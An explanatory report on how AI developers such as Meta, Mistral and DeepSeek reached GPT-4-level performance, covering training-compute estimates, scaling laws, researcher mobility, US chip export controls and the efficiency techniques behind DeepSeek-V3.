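Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses two to multiply by the parameter and add the result, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, that gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15.6 × 10¹² tokens) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, Meta's 16,384 chips would need 67 days of continuous running to do this. In practice, training stopped many times, and faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions that Meta lists.

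For a mixture of experts, the formula for training compute counts only the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10²⁵ and make it look like a larger training run than Llama 3.1 405B. For the same reason, the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is little help in estimating its training compute. If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, as unofficial accounts say, most of those parameters were inactive for any one token.

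### How many developers reached GPT-4's scale

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found few models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more by the end of March 2024. The largest downloadable model at that point was Falcon-180B, trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Llama 3.1 405B, released less than four months later, used ten times as much compute as Falcon-180B. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP from 12 companies. Seven of the companies were American and three were Chinese, and the other two were Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

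Epoch searched for candidates among recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, and among the most downloaded large models. It also checked leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have used 10²⁵ FLOP. It then estimated each candidate's compute. Where the developer had published enough information, Epoch multiplied parameters by tokens, or the number of chips by the training time. For many of the others, it fitted a curve relating compute to benchmark scores and used it to estimate compute from the model's scores.

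Working backwards is much less reliable. When Epoch tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, and it put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and it lists another 22 models that it could not rule out.

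The training compute estimate for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was derived from the model's benchmark scores, so it is not evidence that Anthropic matched GPT-4's scores by matching its compute. Llama 3.1 405B is much better evidence of a link between compute and scores because Meta published both the training inputs and the results.

The leading developers' training compute grew slowly for a while. Rahman and colleagues calculated that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The only models on Epoch's later list with estimates above that level are Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. Epoch puts GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of mid-2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than twice GPT-4's figure. The estimates are rough, and Epoch has none for o1, but they suggest that rivals caught up unusually easily in 2024 because OpenAI had not yet released anything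 much larger than GPT-4.

### Whether diminishing returns draw developers together

Even a leader that keeps spending more may not stay far ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading company whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times more effective each year. The leader's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year and the small developer's about fourfold. They take the loss from a scaling law of Hoffmann's type:

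loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. Doubling the compute removes about 10% of the rest, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. If both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, then under the formula the gap in loss between them is widest after 3.3 years, at about 0.20, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to about 0.09.

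The conclusion assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same kind of text, that the small one gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does, and that lower loss translates fairly regularly into greater ability. Gundlach and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning and artificial training data could break the first assumption, because a model trained that way no longer only imitates human text. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss could decide who wins in competitive settings.

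Their evidence is also mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run have been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But among models with the same number of parameters, the gap to the leader seems to have stayed constant or grown. Their model of training did not predict that the gap in their price comparison would be widest in 2023 and 2024. Their curve linking loss to MMLU also levels off at 80%, the highest score in their data, so it is of little use for a model that scored 86.4%.

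Anthropic, Google and Meta were not meek in this sense, since each could afford a run about as large as OpenAI's. But the same formula applies to them, and with the compute estimates in the table above, it gives a loss of 1.83 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.81 for Gemini Ultra, although Google used three times as much compute. If that is about right, no company could have gained much of a lead in these years by spending two or three times as much as its large rivals, unless it also had better data or methods.

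In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability depends on how we measure ability. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the leader and the small developer eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it does not. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

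For example, one software engineer might check AI-written code every few hours and want as few mistakes as possible in each batch. Since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, cheap models will eventually be about as good for her as expensive ones. Another engineer might want to hand over the longest task that AI can complete half the time. Task length has no upper limit, so the leading model will keep its advantage for him.

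The same scores can support both conclusions. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on a test are less than a point apart, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's scaling law. If each extra nine in the success rate is worth as much as the last, a developer whose compute keeps growing faster than its rivals' will keep pulling further ahead.

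Epoch's index is closer to the second kind of measure. Fogelson and colleagues cite work that used item response theory, the method behind the index, and found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, diminishing returns don't close the gap. A rival that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind, and if compute grows 14-fold a year, it reaches each level about ten months after the leader. With half the leader's compute, it would take about three months. Diminishing returns can therefore explain why scores bunch together on tests such as MMLU, but rivals needed similar compute or better methods to match the leader on Epoch's index.

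### Which causes this case supports

Meta's route to GPT-4's level is well documented and is consistent with developers reaching similar capabilities through shared inputs and published methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost 50 times the compute and about eight times as much text as its largest Llama 2 model. It credits the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale, and it made only small changes to the network. Like OpenAI and Google, it took much of its text from the public web.

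The companies could use different chips, however. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips of its own design, spread over several data centres, and developed its own ways to keep training going when machines failed. Google and Meta both had the money to obtain enough computing power.

The evidence that published scaling laws helped rivals match GPT-4 comes from the companies' own reports. Google followed Hoffmann's approach to decide how much text to train its largest Gemini models on. Meta cites both Kaplan and Hoffmann for its method, and OpenAI cites similar work for its forecasts. OpenAI published Kaplan's 2020 paper and Google's subsidiary DeepMind published Hoffmann's, so before GPT-4 existed the leaders had already made public much of what rivals needed. Anthropic is a weaker example because its founders included Kaplan, McCandlish and others who wrote the 2020 paper at OpenAI, and they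 would have known the method even if OpenAI had never published it.

The Chinese models are harder to explain by better algorithms alone. At 2.8 times a year, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of about 3.6 in the 15 months before Qwen2-72B came out, but Qwen2-72B used seven times less than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 used 21 times less, when about 3.3 times less was expected. OpenAI had settled GPT-4's design some time before its release, so methods had longer to improve than these dates suggest. Errors in the scores and in GPT-4's estimated compute could explain more of the difference. Training on GPT-4's answers, which were available to buy throughout this period, could also have helped, but compute figures cannot show whether anyone did this.

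GPT-4 also proved that its level of performance was reachable, and its published scores gave rivals specific targets. It probably didn't change the direction of their research much. The number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP had already jumped to 21 in 2022, most of them before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had seen GPT-4, and it doubled to 42 in 2023. Developers already knew from scaling laws that larger models would predict text better, but not whether those models could pass a bar exam or attract paying customers. GPT-4 showed that a model could pass the exam and provided strong evidence that it could attract customers. It therefore more likely sped up rivals' spending than showed them what to build. Records of when each company ordered its chips would help test this, but the companies have not published them.

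## Mistral and the movement of researchers between developers

Mistral AI, a Paris company, is a good case for studying what researchers take with them when they leave a developer, because it started with no models and its founders' earlier work is public. Arthur Mensch of DeepMind founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta. Lample and Lacroix were among the 14 people who wrote the paper on LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had introduced two months earlier. Mensch had helped write the Chinchilla paper on scaling laws.

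Investors put €105 million into Mistral within weeks, based on a pitch deck, according to Prometheus Root's *Arthur Mensch*, an unsigned online profile. The company raised about €385 million more in December 2023.

### From Mistral 7B to Mistral Large

The table gives the company's own MMLU scores for its first three main models. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

| Model | Release | Months after founding | MMLU | A model it outscored |
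|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 5 | 60.1% | Llama 2 13B (55.6%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 8 | 70.6% | GPT-3.5 (70.0%) |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 10 | 81.2% | Claude 2 (78.5%) |

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that their 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they tried, and beat the largest comparable Llama 1 model, which had 34 billion parameters, in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Mistral Large came closest to the frontier, but it was still five points behind GPT-4 on MMLU almost a year after GPT-4's release. Mistral let anyone download the weights of the first two models but kept those of Mistral Large private.

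Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, needed little computing power. Mistral has not published how much text it used. If it used 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, the usual six operations per parameter per token give about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/250 of the estimate for GPT-4. A thousand H100 chips, running at the speed Meta later got from its own, would finish in two and a half days. Five times as much text would still take less than two weeks. A company with €105 million could afford that and many failed attempts, so a large budget does not explain the difference between Mistral 7B and Meta's models.

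### What the founders brought and what was in print

Most of Mistral 7B's design was public. It is a transformer much like LLaMA, with two changes that reduce the computing resources it needs to run. When a transformer writes text, it compares each new token with earlier ones in many parallel comparisons, called attention heads. To avoid repeating work, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. One of the two changes is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Mistral 7B has 32 heads and eight sets, so the stored numbers take up a quarter of the space they would if each head had its own set.

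In sliding window attention, each layer attends to only the last 4,096 tokens. The model can still use information from earlier tokens, because each of the 32 layers can carry it another 4,096 tokens forward, for a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens.

Researchers had described sliding windows years earlier. Google's paper on grouped-query attention came out in May 2023, after Mistral was founded. The founders could have learned of the technique from the paper, or from colleagues before they left.

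*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral as a mixture of experts. Every layer has eight blocks of parameters (the "experts"), and a small router network chooses two of them for each token. The model has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token, yet it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, which uses all 70 billion. Google researchers had been publishing work on this kind of network since 2017, and Mistral made the idea work at a useful size within eight months of its founding.

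At least half of the 18 people who wrote the Mistral 7B paper had recently helped build or study very large language models. Four had co-written the LLaMA paper (Lample, Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril) and two the Chinchilla paper (Mensch and Diego de las Casas). Three others had worked on BLOOM, an open model that an international group of volunteers released in 2022.

An outsider could also have learned a lot from their earlier papers. Meta had described LLaMA's network, its mixture of data sources and the size of its training runs. But someone who knows the sources still may not know exactly how to filter billions of web pages, or what to do when the loss suddenly jumps weeks into training. This practical knowledge is what the staff are most likely to have brought with them, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Mistral has disclosed almost nothing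 about its own training data.

Mistral's early results fit the idea that researchers carried know-how between developers, because the company was strongest where its recruits had worked. Chinchilla and LLaMA both aimed to get more ability out of fewer parameters, and Mistral 7B achieved this.

That early advantage did not last. By May 2025, Mistral's best model was eight to eleven months behind the leaders on Epoch's index. Two years of work at companies with far more chips had overtaken what the founders knew in early 2023. Some of that work was on reasoning models, which hardly existed when the founders left their previous employers.

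### A French model with a Chinese design

Mistral's leaders said they meant to learn from DeepSeek. Anjney Midha, a board member and investor, argued in early 2025 that Mistral could study and absorb DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, then add its own billion dollars of spending. He claimed this would yield ten times more output from the same compute (Kowatek, *Mistral board member and a16z VC Anjney Midha says DeepSeek won’t stop*, 2025). In March, Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that in open source "you have different companies that are building on top of one another". He promised models that would outperform DeepSeek's latest (PYMNTS, *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch*). Goldman's *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (2025) reported that competing with DeepSeek was one reason for Mistral's renewed interest in open models.

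Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025, 341 days after DeepSeek-V3. The two networks are almost the same.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the language model | 671 billion | 673 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 39 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
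| Experts used per token | 8 | 4 |

The parameter counts for Large 3 come from Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, and most of the other dimensions come from a page of the same name by the cloud provider Vultr. Raschka inspected the published weights and concluded that the architecture is exactly DeepSeek-V3's, except that Mistral doubled the size of each expert and halved their number. The total size of the experts is therefore the same, and four large experts use as many parameters per token as eight small ones.

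Code in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, also links Large 3 to DeepSeek. It directly uses the classes written for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, to build the small companion model that drafts text for Large 3 to check. Mistral's model card does not mention DeepSeek, but two teams are very unlikely to settle independently on 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token, so Mistral almost certainly started from DeepSeek's published design.

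Mistral's model probably did not start from DeepSeek's weights. Mistral states that it trained the model "from the ground up" on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Raschka also thinks this is likely, because Mistral used its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a model trained with one tokenizer cannot simply switch to another. The model's larger experts are further evidence, since DeepSeek's parameters would not fit into them without reworking.

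Mistral did not have to search for a design, but it still had to pay for the training run. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, or about 39 days on 3,000 similar chips. Mistral could easily afford that by late 2025. Agarwal, in *Mistral sees AI as utility, emphasis more on efficiency*, reports that it raised over $2 billion that September in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, Nvidia's engineers also wrote routines for the model's attention and experts and worked with Mistral on the drafting method. A supplier that does this for many customers may also spread know-how between rivals.

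Raschka judged Large 3 to be about level with DeepSeek's V3.1, but clearly weaker than the reasoning version of V3.2, which DeepSeek had released the day before Large 3. A published network architecture was enough to bring Mistral close to DeepSeek's ordinary models. Mistral had no reasoning version of Large 3 at launch, and building one depends much more on post-training than on architecture.

### Founding teams and recruits elsewhere

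Anthropic's founders, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They therefore knew how OpenAI had built GPT-3, but not how it would build GPT-4, which appeared more than two years later. Anthropic matched GPT-4 about three years after they left. Their experience must have helped, but anything specific to GPT-4 had to come from later recruits, publications or Anthropic's own research.

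Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 other founding members, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Four months later, xAI introduced Grok 1, which scored higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Mistral took eight months to reach that level, with much less money. Experienced people with enough chips could apparently rebuild the best technology of late 2022 in well under a year.

DeepSeek, founded in 2023 like Mistral and xAI, reported in January 2024 that its 67-billion-parameter model beat Llama 2 70B on various benchmarks, and that the chat version did better than GPT-3.5 in open-ended tests. DeepSeek had no comparable group of veterans from the leading American laboratories, though its parent, a Chinese hedge fund, had given it an early supply of chips. If DeepSeek was about as fast without such veterans, the speed of Mistral and xAI is weaker evidence that their founders'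 earlier careers mattered.

Staff also kept moving between established companies. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks employment records, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one. Although these moves should have given Anthropic a steady supply of its rivals' know-how, OpenAI stayed at the top of Epoch's index from April to November 2025, so losing staff to a rival did not quickly end its lead. The ratios don't account for the engineers' seniority or what they had worked on, which matters because one person who knows why a training run failed may be more useful to a rival than 20 who don't.

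In June 2025, Meta began hiring from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new "superintelligence lab", with very large pay offers. The Economist reported that a leaked staff list described half of the researchers as coming from China. Meta already had one of the world's largest supplies of chips and could read every published paper, so the hiring shows that its managers thought they lacked something only people could bring. It is harder to establish whether they were right. Meta had released Llama 4 in April, before the recruits arrived, so its models from these three years can't be used to judge what the recruits added.

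### Trade-secret cases

California law makes most non-compete clauses unenforceable, so an engineer can usually leave one AI company and immediately join a rival. The former employer can object only if the engineer takes confidential material. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying files about Grok. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the people it hired, but she allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

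In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them while setting up a company in China.

The accusers had to prove different things in the two cases, but neither case established that stolen material improved a competing model. Ding's crime was taking the files, and xAI's complaint failed early, before anyone examined whether OpenAI had used its material. Court records are therefore a poor measure of how much know-how moves between developers. They also omit the most common kind of transfer, in which an engineer takes no files but remembers that a certain approach didn't work.

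### Where DeepSeek's staff came from

Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They took the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025 and looked each one up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records the institutions authors name on their papers. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201.

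Of those 201, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions, and only four had never listed a Chinese institution. A quarter (49) had listed an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train such researchers without Western help, and that the United States trains many others who then go home.

The study's appendix of American institutions is more useful than the headline share for explaining why DeepSeek kept up. Most of the institutions are universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear. If DeepSeek had caught up by hiring people who had built American frontier models, at least a few of those employers should be on the list. OpenAlex records a job only if the person published something there, so it could miss someone who spent two years at a secretive company, but it is unlikely to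 have missed a large group.

The figures for individuals are less trustworthy. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters, so a catalogue can easily merge two people's careers. The appendix includes a children's hospital in Boston, a fuel-cell maker and several drug companies, where language-model researchers are unlikely to work. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States. Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University, and his usual biography includes no American career, so the profile probably mixes him with someone else.

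*Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) tests such catalogues for this weakness by checking them against full publication lists assembled for 100 scholars in each of several groups. A merged profile tends to add foreign jobs that the person never had, which would make the true share of wholly Chinese careers higher than 55%. Splitting one person into two profiles can hide a period abroad, which would make the true share lower.

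The sample also includes people who are not researchers. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston separately examined the 31 people credited on all five papers, nearly all of whom worked in research and engineering. Half of the 28 with known institutions had spent part of their careers outside China, a slightly higher share than in the whole sample.

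Location can also mislead, because a researcher trained wholly in China may still have learned from an American company. The study lists Daya Guo, one of the main contributors to R1, at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom. Guo did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, so the British address is probably a mistake. With the right address, his time at Microsoft would have counted as Chinese experience.

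Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular view that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median among the 31 regular contributors was 501. The median for the o1 system card's 265 authors at OpenAI was 338, although a few famous researchers raised the average to about 4,400. By this measure, DeepSeek's typical regular contributor was at least as established as the typical o1 author. However, citation counts depend on published research, and OpenAI's staff publish much less of their work.

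A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers was 53.5% (145 of 271), nearly the same as before. The number with some American experience had risen to 80, and most of them were in China. The finding that most DeepSeek authors never worked abroad therefore holds in a larger sample, but the update relies on similar career records and may repeat some of the same errors.

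Even an accurate career history doesn't establish when know-how moved between developers. Fuli Luo, one of the 31 regulars, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. In December, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which matched DeepSeek V3.2 on benchmarks with about half the parameters, according to Raschka. A pretraining run can take longer than a month, so either Luo had started work well before her announcement or Xiaomi's team had done most of the work without her. Even with her exact start date, an outsider would struggle to tell which of the model's methods came from her, because DeepSeek had already published most of its own.

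## DeepSeek-V3 and training under chip export restrictions

DeepSeek, whose design Mistral borrowed for Large 3, could not buy Nvidia's best chips. It trained V3, released on 26 December 2024, on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links to other chips. Nvidia made the H800 so that it could keep selling to China under American export rules. Because those rules restrict an input that developers elsewhere share, V3 is a good test of how much a follower depends on having the same chips as the leader.

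### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

American restrictions on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the regulation *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it was both very fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The speed of these links matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for each other's results.

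A chip that met only one of the conditions was legal, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their speed as 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 and 400 on the H800. Nvidia also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and language models hardly use, but it did not slow the arithmetic that trains language models. When the H800 was new, an industry source told Reuters that it mainly halved the link speed, according to *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023).

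A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the link condition. Officials believed chips like the H800 were nearly as good for training AI as the banned ones. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Its main measure is a chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H800 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800.

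According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its performance score is 4,800 or more. A chip that scores 1,600 or more also needs one if its performance is high for its area, which stops buyers from using a larger number of small modern chips instead. The bureau presumes that it will refuse licences for China, so Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for only about eight months.

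The 2023 rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. CSET pointed out that a Chinese company could still rent advanced chips from a foreign cloud provider.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added two more rules. One required chip manufacturers to check more carefully who was ordering from them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) later corrected its details. The other would have capped exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Nvidia had designed the H20, with fast links and a score of about 2,400, to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and in July it promised to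 grant such licences.

The policy loosened further in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the bureau reviews applications case by case for the Nvidia H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and comparable or weaker chips. The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer as a result. Sales to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, an American laboratory has to test samples, and the applicant has to list any remote users in China. The H200 has the full-speed links, so a Chinese developer with a licence could now get a better chip than the one DeepSeek used for V3.

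The table compares the four chips, with scores worked out from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | Licence needed from the start, normally refused |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | Free until November 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then with a licence |
| H200 | 900 | 15,800 | Normally refused until January 2026, then case by case |

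### Fewer operations and less memory

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek saved computing power, memory and communication. The largest saving came from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which lets each token use only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. In 58 of the 61 layers, 257 small experts replace one large block of parameters. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and weights their outputs by those scores.

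Left uncorrected, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts then fall behind while the others wait, and the underused experts learn little. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only whether the router picks it, not how much weight its output gets. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bonus of each underused one by the same amount. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

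Multi-head latent attention saves memory during text generation by compressing the keys and values that attention heads store. Mistral 7B instead made heads share them. For each token, V3 stores 512 numbers in every layer, from which all 128 heads rebuild their keys and values, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Without compression, each head would need a 128-number key and a 128-number value, for a total of 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many.

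For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, the compressed store of keys and values takes about 9 gigabytes at two bytes a number. Uncompressed, it would take about 510 gigabytes, more than the memory of six H800s at 80 gigabytes each. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller reduction of up to 93.3%, or fifteenfold, probably because it compares against a design that already shares keys and values.

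This compression makes it cheaper to answer users and helps in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers. It does little to explain why V3 was cheap to pretrain, because a model that is only learning to predict existing text does not need the store.

### Shorter numbers

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and half the time to send, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But they are less precise. DeepSeek's format uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, so it has only eight values between one power of two and the next.

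Before converting a table of numbers to this format, a program scales them so that the largest just fits. One unusually large number therefore pushes the smallest ones so close to zero that the format cannot represent them. DeepSeek reduced this problem by scaling small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier affected only its own group. Each group was 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and a 128-by-128 square for the parameters.

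Errors also build up when the H800 adds thousands of 8-bit products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In DeepSeek's test with 4,096 products, the worst-case error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total into more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also used higher precision where errors do most harm, including the router, the attention calculation and the master copy of the parameters. In two smaller trial models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit arithmetic.

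### Communicating while computing

A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so in 58 layers a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results must return. Chips in the same machine exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connection at a practical speed of 160 gigabytes a second. Between machines, data travels over an InfiniBand network at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation.

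DeepSeek trained V3 with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets chips compute and communicate at the same time. Sixteen groups of chips each handle a few of the model's layers and pass their results to the next group. When a batch of text reaches the last group, corrections to the parameters travel back through the groups in reverse order. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends, so each group handles one batch going forward and another going back. It splits the work on each batch into computing and sending steps and staggers them, so that a chip computes for one batch while sending data for the other. If communication would otherwise have doubled the training time, overlapping nearly all of it with computation made training almost twice as fast.

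DeepSeek also limited traffic between machines by letting the router send each token to experts on at most four of them. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each machine, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. To handle these transfers, the engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800 for communication and programmed them partly in a lower-level language than Nvidia's usual tools.

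### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text V3 can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On the company's 2,048 H800s, pretraining would have taken 54 days.

The figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial runs, which included two models, each trained on a trillion tokens, that tested 8-bit arithmetic. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $41 million.

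Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a similarly narrow figure of "a few $10M's" for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fair comparison is therefore between about $6 million and a few tens of millions. Many people instead compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient.

V3 can be compared in more detail with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. The compute figures assume six operations per active parameter per token.

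| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips | 2,048 H800 | 16,384 H100 |
| Chip-hours for pretraining | 2.7 million | About 26 million |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

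V3 needed less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, almost entirely because it used fewer parameters per token. The two models trained on almost the same amount of text. V3 was still the better model. On GPQA's science questions, DeepSeek reported 59.1% for V3 and Meta reported 51.1% for Llama, although the two companies may have run the test differently.

The last row shows that DeepSeek got slightly less useful work out of each H800 than Meta got out of each H100, even though 8-bit arithmetic is in theory twice as fast. DualPipe and the 8-bit arithmetic therefore roughly made up for the H800's slower links and a model design that sends a lot of data between chips. The tenfold saving came from the mixture of experts.

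Outsiders can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek on the amount of training text and the chip-hours. The reported figures are at least consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had used ten times the reported chip-hours on the same text, each H800 would have done useful work at under 2% of its top speed, which is hard to believe of engineers this careful.

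### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Some of V3's design responds to the H800, which partly supports the popular explanation that the export rules backfired by forcing engineers with poor chips to find better methods. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the engineers avoided the common technique of splitting single multiplications across several chips during training, which needs fast links. It also presents DualPipe as a response to the hardware, and the eight fast network cards in each machine as compensation for the slower NVLink.

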